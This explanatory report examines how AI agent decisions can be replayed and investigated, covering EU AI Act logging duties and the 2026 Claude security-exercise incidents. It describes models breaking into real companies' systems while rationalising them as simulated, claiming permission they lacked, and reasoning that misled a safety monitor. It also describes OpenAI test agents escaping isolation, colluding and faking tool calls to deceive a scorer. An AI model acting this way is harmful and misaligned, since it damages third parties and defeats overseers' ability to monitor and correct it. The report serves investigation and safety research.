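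### What breaks a replay in practice

A provider may retire the model before anyone asks about the decision. The provider's customers then can't rerun the model, and a newer one may be more or less likely to approve the same refund. A retailer that uses a downloadable model can avoid this by keeping a copy.

Hidden reasoning is a problem even while the model is available. Customers receive at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, but according to Anthropic's documentation, each response also carries an encrypted copy of the full text, which the customer's software sends back unchanged on later turns. The retailer can't read that copy but can save it, which may be enough to restart the agent between steps, though not partway through its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, while the Claude 4 models return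 summaries.

Existing logs therefore contain little reasoning. In SWE-chat, only 11.5 percent of sessions had any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters. An investigator can't use such fragments to compare an agent's reasons with its actions.

In compaction, software replaces an agent's long context with a shorter version. If the log holds both versions, an investigator can run the agent from each and compare the results to test whether a lost detail would have changed the decision. They need the original messages to restore the lost details, and the shortened version to restart the agent with only the context it had when it made the decision. Guanghui Min and colleagues made a similar comparison at 590 points where compaction had occurred. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Min's team didn't measure whether the environments it rebuilt matched the originals.

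External systems also change after the run, and saved outputs can replace them only while the agent repeats its original requests. Saved copies of the environment can be incomplete. Those in *RippleCP* (2026), a study of checkpoints for programming agents, include files but not running programs or open tool sessions.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

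These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments now in force have postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

An agent that screens résumés falls within the EU AI Act's high-risk categories, while a kettle retailer's refund agent probably doesn't. Article 12 doesn't mention the model's exact context, its chain of thought, its sampling settings or the state of its environment. An employer might comply by logging only each application, the agent's decision and any errors. A regulator could use that log to find the rejected candidates, but not to rerun the agent with a different name on a résumé and see whether the decision changes.

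## A real investigation: the 2026 Claude security incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic found that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had the full transcripts, including the chain of thought, and could restart the models from any point in them. Even so, it published an explanation in July and withdrew it in September.

Each exercise asked a model to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look.

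| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | The company is real but belongs to the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it | The internet is simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped | The internet is a replica, until it recognised a real company |

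### From a false belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, a week after beginning its review. The company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had wrong information, wrote that the systems they found were part of the exercise, and attacked because they believed it. Anthropic added that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real, and cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models respond better.

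Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) followed on 9 September. The company now thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed. Its new diagnosis was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

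Both diagnoses fit the original transcripts, because a model that sincerely thinks it is in a simulation can write the same sentences as one that uses the simulation as an excuse. But the two should respond differently when the evidence changes, so Anthropic edited the transcripts and resampled from them, much as Singh's group does in simulated settings. Anthropic also paused the models at many points to ask them questions, and read their activations.

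### The model that stopped

The research model's assigned target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. While looking for it, the model reached the public internet and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning as it tested whether what it had found was real. It decided it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It then assumed some neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and began to attack them. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

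Anthropic reran the model from that point, letting each rerun continue for up to ten actions:

| Change before the rerun | Reruns in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

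The model backed off in some reruns with the real company and in none with the fictitious one, so the evidence affected its decision. Under Tian and Pearl's bounds, the probability of necessity is 1, meaning that every time the model backed off, it did so because of the name. The zero rate with the fictitious company comes from a limited number of reruns, but even if the true rate were 1 percent, the probability of necessity would be at least 0.82.

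The probability of sufficiency is only 0.055, meaning that if a run continued when the company was fictitious, the real name would have had about a one in eighteen chance of stopping it. The company's name therefore explains why the model could stop at all, but the model would usually have continued even with the real name, and it stopped on this occasion because of random sampling.

In the last row of the table, the model always backed off when its reasoning already contained the statement that the situation was real. Chance therefore probably affected whether the model drew that conclusion from the name, rather than whether it acted on the conclusion. The right comparison for the 100 percent is the 14 percent with a neutral statement, since adding any text to the reasoning may have some effect. Because the inserted statement gave the model the conclusion, the result doesn't show how often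 the model would reach it unaided.

### How likely the model was to stop later

A run can last for hundreds of actions after the model first sees a real company's name, so a model that rarely stops within ten actions might still stop eventually. If every window of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 percent chance, the chance of stopping within n windows would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)ⁿ

For twenty windows, or 200 actions, this is 68 percent. The recorded run had only about 90 actions left, or nine windows, which gives 40 percent.

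The windows may not be independent. Suppose that in one continuation out of ten, the model takes the company's name seriously and has a 55 percent chance of stopping in each window. In the other nine, it settles on some explanation for the name and never stops. The chance of stopping in the first window is again 5.5 percent, but later windows add little:

| Assumption | Stopped after 1 window | After 9 windows | After 20 windows |
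|---|---|---|---|
| Every window is independent | 5.5% | 40% | 68% |
| One continuation in ten can stop | 5.5% | 10% | 10% |
| A model that doesn't stop at once never stops | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Anthropic is unsure whether the decisions were mostly independent or mostly correlated. Correlation seems more likely, because once the model has given an explanation for the name, that explanation stays in its context. Longer reruns could answer the question, but they would need many more simulated tool outputs and might drift further from what would really have happened.

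The 5.5 percent rate also undermines the comparison between models in the July report. A single run that ends in a stop could come from a model that always stops or from one that stops one time in eighteen. When Anthropic had eight other Claude models continue from the same point, the newer Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14 percent of reruns, Mythos 5 in under 1 percent and the other six in none. The research model stopped more often than seven of the eight, although the others were continuing from a history they hadn't written.

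### Why it was there in the first place

The research model's earlier mistake was much more typical of it than the stop. When Anthropic replayed the period in which the model tested the internet, the model concluded in 75 percent of replays that it was in a simulation. Some evidence supported this, such as implausibly fast replies. But a separate copy of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 66 percent of it pointed to the real internet, while the model had interpreted only 31 percent that way during the run.

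In another set of replays, Anthropic gave the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real targets, but it always began looking for others that might be simulated, apparently because it was still trying to finish the task and had no way to give up. When the researchers changed the instructions to let the model end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target. At the later point where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 percent of reruns.

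The lack of an exit was therefore one cause of the break-in, and it's the easiest to fix. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, supports this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to abandon the exercise seven more times and also broke into a third party's system. Anthropic has investigated this incident in less depth than the other three.

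### Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Mythos 5 had much the same evidence but hardly debated what the evidence meant. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security companies' automated scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

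To test whether the model could recognise real systems, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in three cases, or about 1 percent. It had treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed whether the remaining 27 percent was real.

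This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question that the model in the run could ignore. They also weren't given the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave the model some reason to treat a realistic web page as part of the exercise, since security exercises often include realistic details. A fairer test would give the copies the original prompt but none of the model's later reasoning.

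The model's answers also changed during the run, although it was still on the real internet. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to publish the package, it said they might in up to 88 percent of answers. That figure fell to roughly 15 percent by about action 250 and to near zero by the time the model published the package, then jumped to about 40 percent after the software compacted the context. The model's stated belief evidently depended on how its context presented the situation as well as on the evidence.

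The model acknowledged possible harm more often when it was told the operators wouldn't see its answer, in 27 percent of those answers compared with 13 percent of ordinary ones. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 percent of the time. In one exchange, it estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 percent when asked why it was going ahead.

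### Changing what the model said without changing what it did

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, it should have attacked less often when that belief weakened. Anthropic tested this by adding evidence at two early points in the transcript and resampling the next five turns. The table gives approximate results for the second point, just before the model committed to its plan.

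| Evidence added | Reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real | Reruns in which it acted outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | almost none | 45% |

The strongest evidence against the July explanation is that signs of a real system changed what the model wrote in most reruns but had no clear effect on its actions. In one rerun, it wrote that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

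When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model's view of what was real therefore had some influence on its actions, but only when the evidence left no room for doubt. This fits recklessness better than an honest mistake, because a careful agent that thought its target might be real would stop to check, and the model never tested the question systematically.

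Reminding the model to interact only with systems that the task explicitly named could also stop it, but the effect faded quickly. The table shows how often the model stopped, depending on how many of its own turns came between the reminder and the next action.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

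Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a model continues a course of action because it has already started. It found the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined in depth. But the experiment may exaggerate how quickly a reminder wears off. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, the model was reading a history in which it had already ignored the instruction several times. A real run would rarely reach that point, since the model would usually have stopped as soon as it read the reminder.

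Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled a monitoring model meant to catch such behaviour. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. After the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the actions and tool results, it flagged about 50 percent. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the incident as having no real consequences. In contrast, the monitor would probably have missed the research model's break-in if that model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.

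### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users. In later questioning, it said 89 percent of the time that the company was real and 75 percent of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. Its reasons for claiming permission were that it could reach the site from the exercise network and that the name matched the fictional target's.

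Making the company look more real should therefore have had little effect on the attack, while evidence against the permission should have reduced it. Anthropic tried both:

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to bypass its login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
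| Site banner saying that access isn't permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note to the model forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns for each version. With that many reruns, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is about 19 percentage points, so the registration record could have had a modest effect that the test missed. The banner's effect was far too large to be chance. It is also more informative than the note's effect, because the banner was something the model observed on the site, whereas the note was an order.

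So an assumption about permission was part of what led Opus 4.7 to attack. That doesn't make the attack reasonable, because the model had the information it needed to reject the assumption. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. But in reruns of key moments, it questioned its authorisation only 1.5 percent of the time.

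If someone had tested only for realism, they would have seen Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 respond in much the same way and might have concluded that both were indifferent to real harm. The banner shows that Opus 4.7, at least, was sensitive to something other than realism.

### Where the tendency came from

Knowing what influenced a decision doesn't explain why the model was prone to make it. Anthropic looked for an explanation in the models' training and found no single cause. Training often takes place in simulated environments, which may have made the models too quick to conclude that they are in one. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. The rate fell during training, so training didn't seem to be rewarding this behavior.

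Training can also reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic trained a second version of Mythos 5, starting from a midway point in its training, with more exercises that rewarded respecting limits, such as giving up when a task was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more biased reasoning, the midway version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version with the additional exercises 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because its employees found the model more usable without them, but now considers this a mistake.

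### How far the new diagnosis holds

The September assessment has several limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. In reruns that lasted more than one turn, another Claude model wrote the tool outputs, which may have differed from real ones. The reruns also began partway through an attack, with the earlier misbehaviour still in the context, which may explain some of the persistence they measured. The results therefore don't show how often a model would start such an attack.

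To estimate that, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. But whenever the models did this, they had written, correctly this time, that some or all of the situation was fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

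Language models did most of the grading, and the researchers couldn't check every verdict. A grader that is too strict or too lenient affects all versions of a test similarly, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between versions, such as the effect of the banner, than in single percentages, such as the 79 percent. The wording of questions also changed the models' answers.

Written descriptions of Mythos 5's activations are consistent with the other evidence, but they wouldn't support the diagnosis alone. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its environment as simulated, the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. They also suggested that the model was rationalising in 4 percent of the answers in which it denied causing harm. But the descriptions can be wrong, and a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text the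 model was writing.

Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a weak reason to prefer the chain of thought, since reading it had just led the company to the wrong explanation in July. The edited reruns did the most to overturn that explanation.

### What outside investigators have found

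METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff as well as transcripts. It doesn't appear to have published any findings from the investigation by early December 2026. METR did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October, but that review covers a different document and relied on that document alone.

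The closest thing to an independent check concerns a separate incident. In July, during AISI's own security tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), this caused no real-world harm. In its first report, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the institute was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

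Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. This supports the September diagnosis, since the model didn't need to believe its targets were fake to attack them. The question may have prompted the model to consider harm it would otherwise have ignored, but ignoring that harm would still be a form of recklessness.

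The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

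### An investigation without reruns

In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, but they couldn't query the research model behind roughly 95 percent of the agents, so they couldn't rerun its decisions.

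They therefore had to rely on the reasons the agents had written. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for a way to cheat. The investigators had AI analysts sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each:

| Stated reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that would score their work | 97 |
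| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared access or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever might turn up | 44 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave more than one reason, so we can't tell from the counts which was necessary. An agent that wanted to learn about the scoring might have joined anyway because hundreds of others were doing so. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it". The timing is some evidence that the agents influenced each other. Participation rose from about 20 percent of the agents active on the message board to more than 90 percent after one of them announced a way in. But that announcement also made the attack more likely to succeed, which would give even an agent that didn't care what its peers were doing a reason to join.

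The records were also partly unreliable, because about 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked in small tests of a method for deceiving the scoring program. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail. Even a perfect classification would show only what the agents had written, which is the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic a month earlier. To test whether the other agents' messages mattered, someone with access to the research model would have to restart it with those messages removed.
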